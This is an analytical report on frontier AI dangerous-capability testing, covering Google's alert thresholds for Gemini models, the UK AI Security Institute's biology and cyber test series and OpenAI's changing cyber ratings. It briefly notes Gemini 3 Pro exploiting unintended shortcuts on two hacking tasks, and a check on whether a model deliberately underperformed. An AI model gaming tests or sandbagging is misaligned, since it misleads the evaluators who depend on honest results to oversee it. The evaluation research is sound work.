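Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, after they saw the trial's results. They put the chance at 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded in a repeat of the trial. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast for the AI group's success rate in a 2026 repeat was 7%.

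## Google's alert thresholds for Gemini 2.5

Google's safety policy sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels to warn that a model is approaching them. In 2025, Google announced that its models had reached two of these thresholds. It published the cyber alert by early May, and its next major model, in November, was still below the cyber Critical Capability Level. It published the CBRN alert in August, and wrote in the same document that it could not rule out that the model had already reached the CBRN level.

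### What an alert obliges Google to do

In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models every time their "effective compute" grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines the computing power behind a model with its size, its training data and improvements in algorithms. Google wanted an alert to trigger before a model came within one testing interval of a Critical Capability Level. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* objected that this schedule was an "aim", not a commitment, and that Google had not tied specific safeguards to specific test results.

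Version 2.0, which applied when Google released Gemini 2.5, addressed the second objection better than the first. Google dropped the numbers and wrote only that it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any that looked like an exceptional advance. But it did require an internal governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that reached a Critical Capability Level. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

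When a model triggers an alert, Google must assess how close the model is to the critical capability level, analyze the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans center on safeguards, but if the model is still far from the level, the plan may only add more tests. In 2024, Google wrote that it "would" pause work or add further protocols, such as more precise tests, if a model triggered an alert before safeguards were ready. By 2025, Google wrote that the plan "may" involve a pause.

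### How wide the gap must be

Suppose that a test has a maximum score of 100 and that a score of 80 corresponds to the Critical Capability Level. Scores rise by 4 points a month, and the company tests every three months, so a model can gain 12 points between tests. If the alert is at 68, a model that scores 67 today will score 79 at the next test, which will catch it just in time. If scores rise by 8 points a month instead, the same model will reach 91 and pass the level unnoticed. To avoid this, the company needs

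gap ≥ monthly rise × months between tests

A gap of this size gives no guarantee of time to prepare. In the slower case, the model that scored 67 trips the alert three months later at 79, about a week before it reaches 80. If safeguards take four months to build, the company needs

gap ≥ monthly rise × (months between tests + months to prepare)

| Monthly rise | Months between tests | Gap needed to avoid missing the level | Gap needed for four months' notice |
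|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 | 12 | 28 |
| 4 points | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 points | 3 | 24 | 56 |
| 8 points | 1 | 8 | 40 |

Testing more often only partly closes the gap between the alert and the score a company is worried about, because the safeguards take four months however often it tests. If scores rise by 8 points a month, a company that tests monthly still has to set its alert at 40 to have safeguards ready by the time scores reach 80.

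The smaller gap matches Google's stated aim, which is to set alerts so that if a model stays below one, Google can assume that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the Critical Capability Level. Google calls this an assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that capability rises without large jumps. A new training method that added 20 points in one release would exceed most of the gaps in the third column, so Google also tests exceptional models outside the regular schedule.

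### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cyber alert

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a first version of the card on 16 April and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". It said it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models become generally available. This schedule is consistent but doesn't address the complaint, because people outside Google were already using the model.

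Google had published the results by 9 May, about six weeks after the launch, in an updated version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It wrote there that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level. Alert thresholds should work this way if they are set far enough below those levels.

Google tested cyber capability with two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, graded easy (college student), medium (graduate student) or hard (experienced professional). The older set tests whether a model can attack by itself. The newer "key skills" set covers finding information about a target, building tools, using them and staying hidden. Google uses it to estimate uplift, reasoning that automating even part of this work would make attacks cheaper.

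| Tasks solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | Gemini 3 Pro, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older set, easy | 75 of 76 | Not repeated | 73 of 76 | Retired |
| Older set, medium | 10 of 13 | Not repeated | 13 of 13 | Retired |
| Older set, hard | 1 of 13 | Not repeated | 3 of 13 | Retired |
| Key skills, easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Not reported |
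| Key skills, medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 17 of 28 | Not reported |
| Key skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Full simulated attacks | None | None | None | 0 of 13 |

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its cyber uplift level, which at the time meant a tenfold cut in the cost of serious attacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the level itself, because the model still failed most of the hard tasks, which Google considered closest to real attacks. It thought a model might reach the level within "the next few months". In response, it decided to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. In the formula above, those steps shorten the time between tests and the time needed to prepare.

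Google did not publish the score that triggers the alert or the score that would correspond to the Critical Capability Level, so outsiders cannot work out the gap between them. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) rated the detail in Google's CBRN reporting as moderate and Anthropic's as high.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every CBRN multiple-choice set Google reported, including an early version of SecureBio's virology questions. Experts who graded its answers to open-ended questions found them more detailed and accurate, though Gemini 2.0 could already provide much of the content. Google found that the model did not consistently get a user past the main obstacles to building a weapon and had not reached the CBRN alert. Google was therefore confident that no model developed before the next regular test would reach that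 level.

### Deep Think and the CBRN alert

Twelve weeks later, on 1 August, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google was no longer sure whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level and needed further study to decide. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Before its release, Google had said that it was "taking extra time" over safety evaluations, as SecurityBrief reported.

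The multiple-choice scores had risen again, but Google based its decision mainly on expert red-teaming and the model's general capabilities. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios involving an attacker with few resources. Google then asked them how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google published none of the estimates, so outsiders cannot compare them with the uplift ratios in Anthropic's trials.

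Other evidence was less alarming. The model still did not consistently get past every main obstacle, and outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice.

Google took a precautionary approach, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier that summer. It released Deep Think with these safeguards:

- Google limited how much each user could ask, and trained and filtered the model to withhold help that would materially assist an attack.
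- An automated system reviewed usage after the fact and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists.
- Google could disable the accounts of people who seriously misused the model.
- Red teams kept looking for ways around the defenses.

An internal council reviewed the safety case before launch. Google's security for the model's weights already met the standard the company recommends at this level. That standard is fairly modest because Google thinks attackers with few resources are unlikely to steal a model.

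The public learned of the alert and the possible crossing on the same day, so the lead time, as defined here, was zero. Because the alert arrived together with the model, it could not help hospitals or vaccine makers prepare before the release. Google was better prepared, since it had spotted an unusual model, tested it outside the regular schedule and had safeguards running at launch. But in May it had expected an ordinary testing interval to be enough. Either the alert threshold was too close to the capability level, or one new reasoning method had produced a larger jump than the gap allowed for.

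### Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) says that later analysis confirmed that Deep Think was below the CBRN level. If so, Google's expectation in May was correct. Google did not describe the analysis, so it is hard to know how much confidence the reversal deserves.

Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had not reached even the CBRN alert. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on laboratory question sets, especially one on DNA cloning, and about the same on SecureBio's virology questions. Google had changed its framework in September to focus on expected real-world harm, calling the new version "more appropriately calibrated", so a more capable model could stay below an alert threshold that its predecessor had reached.

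There was also new evidence in the model's favor. Experts compared its help at each stage of an attack with what the internet alone offers, and found it mostly saved time. Outside testers concluded that it helped technically trained users work faster but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's description of the trial matches the Active Site trial, in which AI did not measurably help novices. Google didn't report how Gemini 3 Pro would have fared under the old rules, so we can't tell how much of the new judgment came from the evidence and how much from the new definition. Google still kept its CBRN safeguards in place, which limits the harm if that judgment is wrong.

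The cyber results, by contrast, rose. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills tasks, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google. Google had earlier reported 4 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. It counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts from 50 to 100 per task. A model with a 2% chance per attempt solves a task 64% of the time in 50 attempts and 87% of the time in 100, so some of the rise from 4 to 6 may come from the extra attempts.

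Gemini 3 Pro got only 75 attempts, so extra attempts cannot explain its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did have better tools, including web search, and Google warned that the scores were not strictly comparable. The model also used unintended shortcuts on two of the 11 tasks it was credited with solving. Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. Without them, it would have solved 9.

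Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all of the hard tasks, so Google needed another way to show that the model was below the Critical Capability Level. Google had commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack, and the model finished none of them. This is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks by itself, but weaker evidence about uplift, since a human attacker could take over where the model gets stuck. Google also did not report how far the model got in each attack.

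Google again concluded that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the capability level itself, and kept its safeguards in place. To interpret the scores, it had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years, asking experts what each phase had cost and estimating how much of each phase AI could automate.

The cyber alert was a more useful warning than the CBRN one, giving Google about six months to prepare. That time could have run out quickly, since the hard-task score stayed at 4 of 12 from spring until August and then reached 11 by November. Someone watching only the hard tasks would have had little warning of the rise.

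### Google's models in 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical capability level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of Google's document. When every new flagship reaches the alert threshold, outsiders can learn little from it about how much closer each model is to the critical level.

In April 2026, Google revised its framework to describe alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than Critical Capability Levels, after describing them as "significantly below" those levels in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The revision also allows a response plan to move an alert threshold if the model that triggers it turns out to be far from the critical level. Setting alerts closer to the critical level could make them more informative, but a smaller gap is safe only if progress is slower or testing is more frequent. Google still requires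 alert thresholds to account for progress before the next assessment, so the change may be partly one of wording.

Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the revision an improvement overall, but criticized its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. It also pointed out that this was the only version Google had released without a press release. However, Google DeepMind (2025) explained the change in a passage it added to its blog post about the previous version.

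Google has since published more about its assessments in its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has about ten pages on CBRN risk. They include separate assessments against the Critical Capability Level and the new lower tier, the results of outside testing, and a check on whether the model deliberately underperformed.

Google has also begun to restrict who can use its strongest cyber models, which was not among the safeguards it listed in 2025. It offered Gemini 4 Carbon, announced later that month, first to vetted defenders through a program called Fairwind, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). Google said the model beat its rivals on tests of finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws, and reported a score of 88.2% on one of them, SEC-bench Pro.

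## The UK AI Security Institute's test series

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a more consistent test record than the AI companies. It has tested models from different companies since November 2023, often with the same private questions and tasks, and it does not sell models itself. Each company's own results are hard to compare over time because the tests changed. Google retired its older hacking tasks and rewrote its thresholds between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and OpenAI and Anthropic also changed some of their tests during 2025.

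### Five models in May 2024

The institute published its first results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* in May 2024. According to its *Fourth progress report*, the tests took place in April, on models already available to the public. The institute tested five models and identified them only by colors.

The models answered more than 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Specialists answered questions from the same sets, with web access and up to an hour per question. Most models did about as well as the specialists, and the Purple model beat them on advanced biology questions that asked for ideas. When models had to write code for laboratory robots, they sometimes invented functions that did not exist. Only two specialists answered each basic biology question and three answered each chemistry question, so the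 human scores were uncertain.

An AI model graded the answers. The institute compared its grades with those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The AI grader's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between human graders. If chance alone would produce agreement on 40% of answers, the AI grader agreed with humans on about 71% of answers, and humans agreed with each other on about 88%. The AI grader marked a wrong answer as correct less than 1% of the time, so most disagreements were over which answers deserved partial credit.

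The models were much weaker at hacking. The institute gave them 83 capture-the-flag tasks from a contest for high school students, 12 from a contest for university students, and 10 written by its own experts. The best models solved more than half of the high school tasks but made little progress on the university ones. They did about as well on the institute's own unpublished tasks, which suggests that they had not simply memorized published solutions.

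In the spring of 2024, several models had expert-level knowledge of biology and roughly a high school student's skill at hacking. Three months later, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats. That rating is compatible with expert-level knowledge, because Low meant the model helped about as much as textbooks do, and a specialist's knowledge is mostly in textbooks and papers. The institute stressed that its tests could not show whether a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

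### The joint tests of late 2024

Later that year the institute and its US counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested two models before release. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests and shared early findings with the developer before launch.

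To test cyber capability, UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 of them private, and rated each by the skill it required. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from professional-level contests. Each model had ten attempts at each task, and the institutes counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Tasks solved | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | o1 |
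|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK tasks, non-expert level | 52% | 82% | 90% | 79% |
| UK tasks, apprentice level | 0% | 29% | 36%, later 46% | 46% or 36% |
| US tasks (Cybench) | 27.5% | 32.5% | 32.5%, later 35% | 45% |

These percentages are based on very few tasks. UK AISI had 14 apprentice-level tasks in October, so the upgraded Claude beat the June version by five tasks to four. In December, UK AISI counted 13 such tasks and reported 46%, or six tasks, for the same upgraded model. The score therefore rose more between October and December, with no change to the model, than it had with the upgrade.

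The o1 result is even less certain. UK AISI reported 46% at apprentice level in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. No whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36%, so that figure may be an error. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes worked around these faults, but UK AISI said it could not judge the upper limit of the model's ability in the time it had.

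o1 had a clearer lead in US AISI's results. It solved 18 of the 40 Cybench tasks, including every task that any other model solved and three cryptography tasks that no other model solved. Each model's score had a margin of error of about eight points, but much of that came from which tasks were in the set. Because every model faced the same tasks, the lead is more convincing than the margin suggests.

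UK AISI also helped the upgraded Claude with tasks it had failed, as a human attacker might. On one task, the model found two of the three flaws but could not complete the central step even with hints. On another, staff gave it the right strategy and part of the code, and it still failed. Failure despite this help is better evidence of a limit on the model's ability than a low score from a model working alone.

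In biology, US AISI used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The upgraded Claude scored well below human experts on laboratory protocols, DNA cloning and scientific figures. It matched them on reading tables and slightly beat them on analyzing DNA and protein sequences, but only with access to software tools. o1 scored below the experts on sequences as well. When US AISI rewrote some of the sequence questions so that models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, most scores fell, evidently because the list of options had been giving models some help.

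UK AISI withheld its own biology findings from both reports. It later disclosed that models had already passed the experts on its private troubleshooting questions by the middle of 2024, but readers of the reports would have concluded that the best models were still mostly below expert level in biology.

### Biology from 2022 to 2025

The UK AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

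The institute reports most biology results relative to the score of human specialists. The table below converts them to ordinary scores.

| Test | Expert score | When a model first passed | Best score by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | About 61% |
| Open-ended chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 | Above experts, by less than in biology |
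| Laboratory troubleshooting, in text | 44% (biology), 38% (chemistry) | Mid-2024 | Just under 84% (biology) |
| Writing a feasible protocol | Pass mark of 5 out of 10 | Late 2024 | Above the pass mark |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Second quarter of 2025, on two of the three | Not stated |

Scores measured relative to experts exaggerate some differences between tests. A perfect model would score 163% above experts on a test where they score 38%, but only 56% above them on a test where they score 64%. A model that looks far ahead of experts on one test and slightly ahead on another may therefore be nearly as good at both.

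In 2022 models scored roughly 23% on the open-ended biology questions, about 40% lower than the experts. They gained about 38 points over the next three years and passed the experts about halfway through that period.

Models passed the more practical tests later. They first learned to answer questions, then to troubleshoot an experiment described in text, then to write a full protocol, and finally to diagnose a fault from a photograph. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explained in *Long-Form Tasks* (December 2024) that the institute had built longer tests because most tests at the time were sets of short questions. The institute published that method in the same quarter that models began to write feasible protocols, so the public had seen no earlier results from the test.

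Models had already passed the first four tests in the table by February 2025, when OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" and Anthropic said its next model might need ASL-3. The two warnings therefore fit the government's private evidence well. They came before the photograph test, which most resembles a novice asking for help in the lab.

Models still struggled to complete a biological design task from start to finish. On one test, they could find and download DNA sequences from online databases, and they got a perfect score when the institute told them which sequences to fetch. But they often failed to join the sequences in the right order. The institute's study of novices writing protocols found a large benefit from AI but, like the other studies of novices, measured it only in written work.

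### Cyber from 2022 to 2025

In its cyber series, the institute reports the average success rate over ten attempts. The joint tests counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which gives higher figures. On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of tasks in at least one attempt, but its average success rate was 34.5%.

| Model released | What the best models could do |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Averaged above 20% on non-expert tasks for the first time |
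| Late 2023 | Under 9% on apprentice tasks |
| Early 2024 | Just over 10% on apprentice tasks |
| Late 2024 | Above 20% on apprentice tasks for the first time |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Completed an expert-level task for the first time |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 50% on apprentice tasks |

The success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose by about ten points during 2024, then by up to 30 points in the next nine months. Cyber ability was therefore improving at an increasing rate, while biology scores rose more steadily.

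Completing an expert-level task is a real but narrow milestone. The institute's set contained only two such tasks at the end of 2024, and the institute has not published how many it had by mid-2025 or how often the model succeeded.

Time horizons give a smoother picture of the same progress. In early 2023 models had a 50% chance of completing cyber tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 the figure was more than an hour. The institute estimated that the horizon doubled about every eight months, an estimate it has since shortened. If h₀ is the horizon at the start, then after t months it is

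h = h₀ × 2^(t/8)

If the horizon doubles every eight months, it grows about 2.8-fold in a year and about twelvefold over the 29 months or so between early 2023 and mid-2025, enough to take a model from six minutes to 72. The institute called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. It based the task lengths on experts' estimates, so misjudging how long the hardest tasks take would change the estimated rate.

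Models did much worse on the institute's cyber ranges. The institute published results for the first three of nine flags on one range. Models had become fairly good at capturing the first, which the institute rates as non-expert level, but they rarely captured the second or third, both rated apprentice level.

Errors accumulating along the chain cannot fully explain this weakness, because the institute scored each flag separately. The best models succeeded on half of the stand-alone apprentice tasks, but success remained low on range steps with the same difficulty rating. A network gives a model more places to look and fewer clues about what matters, which the institute's difficulty ratings apparently do not fully capture. In 2025, a model's score on single tasks was therefore a poor guide to whether it could attack even a simulated network.

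### A steady climb and sudden crossings

Models' ability rose fairly smoothly for three years across the whole set of tests, but on any single test they seem to have gone from failing to passing quite suddenly.

The average score on a set of tasks can rise gradually even when scores on individual tasks jump suddenly. Suppose a set has 20 tasks, and each new model reliably solves one more than the last. The average rises by five percentage points with every release, but each task goes from 0% to 100% in a single release. Anyone who cares about only one task sees no progress until a model solves it. Real results are less tidy, since models often solve a task on some attempts and fail on others, but the same principle applies.

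The clearest sudden change was in troubleshooting from photographs. The institute wrote that until very recently the models' advice had been far worse than a doctoral student's, but in mid-2025 models beat the experts on two of three tasks. Models also went abruptly from completing no expert-level cyber tasks to completing at least one.

Some of the other crossings seem sudden only because they are measured against a single cutoff. A model that scores 39% on the biology questions has passed the experts and one that scores 37% has not, although the two are nearly the same. The cutoff also depends on who took the test. The institute's experts had doctorates or were "equivalent professionals", a group that included people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may know less laboratory biology than a working scientist. Model scores rose by about one point a month, so an expert score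 five points higher would have delayed the crossing by around five months.

The order of the crossings is more reliable than their dates. A modest change in the experts' scores would probably not put photograph troubleshooting ahead of the text questions, because the two crossings were more than a year apart. A government that saw all of the results could reasonably have expected models to pass the experts on the theoretical tests before the practical ones, even if it could not have predicted the month.

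### Limits of the series

The institute's scores are the best independent evidence available, but it does not name the models behind them, so the public cannot use them to check companies' ratings or decisions about particular models. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both came out in the second quarter of 2025, when a model first beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs. If that model was Opus 4, the result would support Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3, and if it was o3, the result would count against OpenAI's decision to keep o3 below High. The institute says it wants to show trends, not rank companies, and anonymity may also make companies more willing to cooperate.

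The institute also keeps its riskiest tasks secret. This prevents misuse and keeps answers out of training data, but outsiders have to trust its judgment about whether a task resembles anything an attacker would do.

The lines on the institute's charts show the best score so far, so they can never fall. A lucky result therefore stays on the chart until a higher score replaces it. If ten equally good models would each score 50% in the long run, with a standard error of five points on each result, the best of the ten would score about 58% on average, and the chart would show progress where there was none. Newer models do not always do better; in the earlier joint tests, for example, o1 scored below Claude on the UK's non-expert tasks. The best model is still the right one to follow when judging danger, because an attacker can choose which model to use.

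The institute dates each model by its original release, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later version. Those older models may therefore look more capable than they were at release, which would make progress look slower than it was.

Automatic grading matters mainly in biology, where an AI model has to judge each open-ended answer and protocol. The institute improved its grader after the May 2024 results and checked selected protocols in a laboratory, but in December 2025 it still described validating AI graders as a significant focus. A grader that scored AI models' writing style too highly would make them appear to surpass the experts earlier than they did on every test it graded. The laboratory checks make a large error of this kind less likely for protocols, but they do not cover the question sets.

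Elicitation probably matters most. Two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised its cyber score by 9.8 percentage points, about as much as the best models had gained on apprentice tasks during most of 2024. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different. The improved scaffold also matched an ordinary scaffold's 25% success rate while processing about 13% as much text, so an attacker who copied it could make many more attempts for the same money. The institute acknowledges that it does not always build such scaffolds and often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, so its curves are lower bounds.

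The record also depends on companies' cooperation. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute can still test a model once it is on sale, but those results come too late to inform the decision to release it.

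## OpenAI's cyber ratings from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3-Codex

The UK institute found that cyber ability improved faster in 2025 than in 2024, but it does not name the models it tested. OpenAI names its models and published a cyber assessment with each major release. It rated GPT-4o Low in August 2024 and deep research Medium in February 2025, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. The scores behind those ratings are hard to compare because OpenAI kept changing its tests.

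### From Low to Medium

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 capture-the-flag tasks from high school, collegiate and professional contests. Given ten attempts at each task, the model solved 19% of the high school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the model often started sensibly but could not change its approach when the first one failed. OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and o1 below Medium, although the US institute found in December 2024 that o1 could solve 45% of a public set of professional-level tasks.

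Deep research was the first model OpenAI rated Medium for cyber. With web browsing turned off, it solved 82% of high school tasks, 55% of collegiate tasks and 47% of professional tasks. Its collegiate score was nearly three times o1's, though OpenAI had tested o1 on a slightly older set. OpenAI counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, which matches the situation of an attacker who can keep trying.

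OpenAI did not think the model posed a significant risk to the public. In a contest, the player gets one well-defined task and a hint, whereas real attackers have to link several flaws, avoid detection and work out which of a network's many details matter. OpenAI promised to build a cyber range to test those skills.

### Answers found online

Deep research did much better with browsing turned on, but mostly because it could look up the answers.

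| Deep research, tasks solved | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 attempts, no browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| 12 attempts, with browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| One attempt, with browsing | 62.9% | 56.8% | 29.6% |
| One attempt, with browsing, after OpenAI removed attempts that found hints or answers | 59.1% | 39% | 17.7% |

Contestants often publish their solutions, and in many attempts the model found crucial steps, or the flag itself, in one of them. After OpenAI removed those attempts, the difference between the scores with and without browsing was within the margin of error.

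Allowing 12 attempts makes the problem worse, because a model that finds a published answer in one attempt out of five will find it at least once in 12 attempts about 93% of the time. On collegiate tasks, browsing added 36 points to the 12-attempt score, while removing the tainted attempts lowered the one-attempt score by about 18 points.

The leaked answers did not affect the rating, because deep research passed OpenAI's threshold for Medium without browsing and fell short of the threshold for High even with it. They do affect comparisons over time. Two months later, OpenAI reported that o3 solved 59% of professional tasks without browsing, which is 12 points above deep research's 47% without browsing but below its 70% with browsing. OpenAI has since focused on results without browsing.

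### A harder set of tasks

In July 2025, OpenAI replaced the task set before it tested ChatGPT agent. The new set had more recent tasks and left out trivial ones. Models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on it, so OpenAI retested o3 and o4-mini on it. ChatGPT agent did slightly better than they did on collegiate tasks and slightly worse on the others, so OpenAI kept its rating below High. In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5 was no better than its predecessors on these tasks.

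OpenAI also stopped reporting the easier levels. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights anyone can download, left out the high school tasks because they were too easy to be very informative about risk. By November, OpenAI reported only professional tasks.

| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
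| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| Deep research, February 2025 | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| o3, April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below High |
| *New task set from here* | | | | |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Slightly above them | Slightly below them | Below High |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Similar to earlier models | Similar | 27% | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | 76% | Below High |
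| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Highest so far | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Treated as High |

The 27% comes from a later comparison in which OpenAI did not state the difficulty level, but it was almost certainly professional. A plot of the professional column would show ability falling by more than half between April and August 2025, although OpenAI thought it had barely changed.

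The 30% to 50% that OpenAI mentioned can't be used to convert old scores to the new set. OpenAI did not say whether it meant percentage points or proportions. On the new set, o3's 59% would become 9% to 29% if it meant points and 30% to 41% if it meant proportions. Converting new scores to the old set gives impossible results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% would become at least 106% using points and at least 109% using proportions. A model that can solve nearly everything on both sets loses little when the tasks get harder, so no fixed correction holds at every level.

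Scores can be reliably compared only within one set. On the old set, professional scores rose 12 points from deep research to o3. On the new set, they hardly changed from o3 to GPT-5, rose 49 points by November, and leveled off after December. Google's results on hard tasks followed a similar pattern in 2025, with no gain until August and a large gain by November.

### The jump in November

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published on 18 November, introduced a model built for long programming jobs. OpenAI rated its cyber capability below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". The company's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and faster work on safeguards.

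OpenAI attributed much of the gain to compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Hacking produces long logs that fill the window quickly, and OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows per task.

The outside tester Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, found no gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The newer model solved 9 of its 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. Irregular had not had time to experiment much with compaction, which is probably why its results differ so much from OpenAI's. Its scores also depend on how many turns it gives a model. In August it allowed 50 turns per challenge, and GPT-5 succeeded in 49% of its attempts at simulated network attacks. In December it allowed up to 1,000 turns, and OpenAI reported a 100% success rate for GPT-5.2.

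GPT-5's 27% may also have understated what the model could do. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered GPT-5 in elite hacking contests. In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and just behind the team ranked third in the world. The two results are compatible, since most people in a very hard contest also solve few tasks, but someone who had read only OpenAI's August results would not have expected GPT-5 to place among the world's best teams.

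The November rise therefore came from both a better model and better elicitation, and nobody has published enough to separate their effects. The distinction hardly matters for an attacker, because compaction was built into the product.

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), OpenAI compared the 27% and 76% results and said it was preparing as though each new model could reach High. Axios reported the warning in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI also described High more concretely than its framework does, as the ability to write working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or to help substantially with complex, stealthy intrusions.

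### The cyber range

OpenAI introduced its cyber range in April 2025 with two scenarios. One imitated the network of a small online shop, and the other was a simpler exercise with two machines. No model solved either one unaided or when given a rough plan of the attack. o3 and o4-mini succeeded only when OpenAI gave them part of the code. ChatGPT agent did no better in July.

In August, OpenAI expanded the range to five scenarios and gave models 30 attempts at the easier ones instead of 16. ChatGPT agent, unchanged since July, solved the simple scenario once. A model with a 1-in-30 chance of success per attempt would fail 16 in a row about 58% of the time, so the July result was weaker evidence of inability than "unsolved" suggests. GPT-5 solved none of the scenarios unaided.

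By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed six of eight scenarios, including the online shop. OpenAI had added three more by mid-December, and the model passed them all, which raised its pass rate from 75% to 81.8%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). Seven weeks later, OpenAI added four harder scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all four and still passed the same nine as before, so its rate fell to 60%.

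| Scenarios passed unaided | Of the 11 used in December | Of the 15 used in February |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (82%) | 9 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 (64%) | 7 (47%), not tested on the four new ones |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (73%) | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) |

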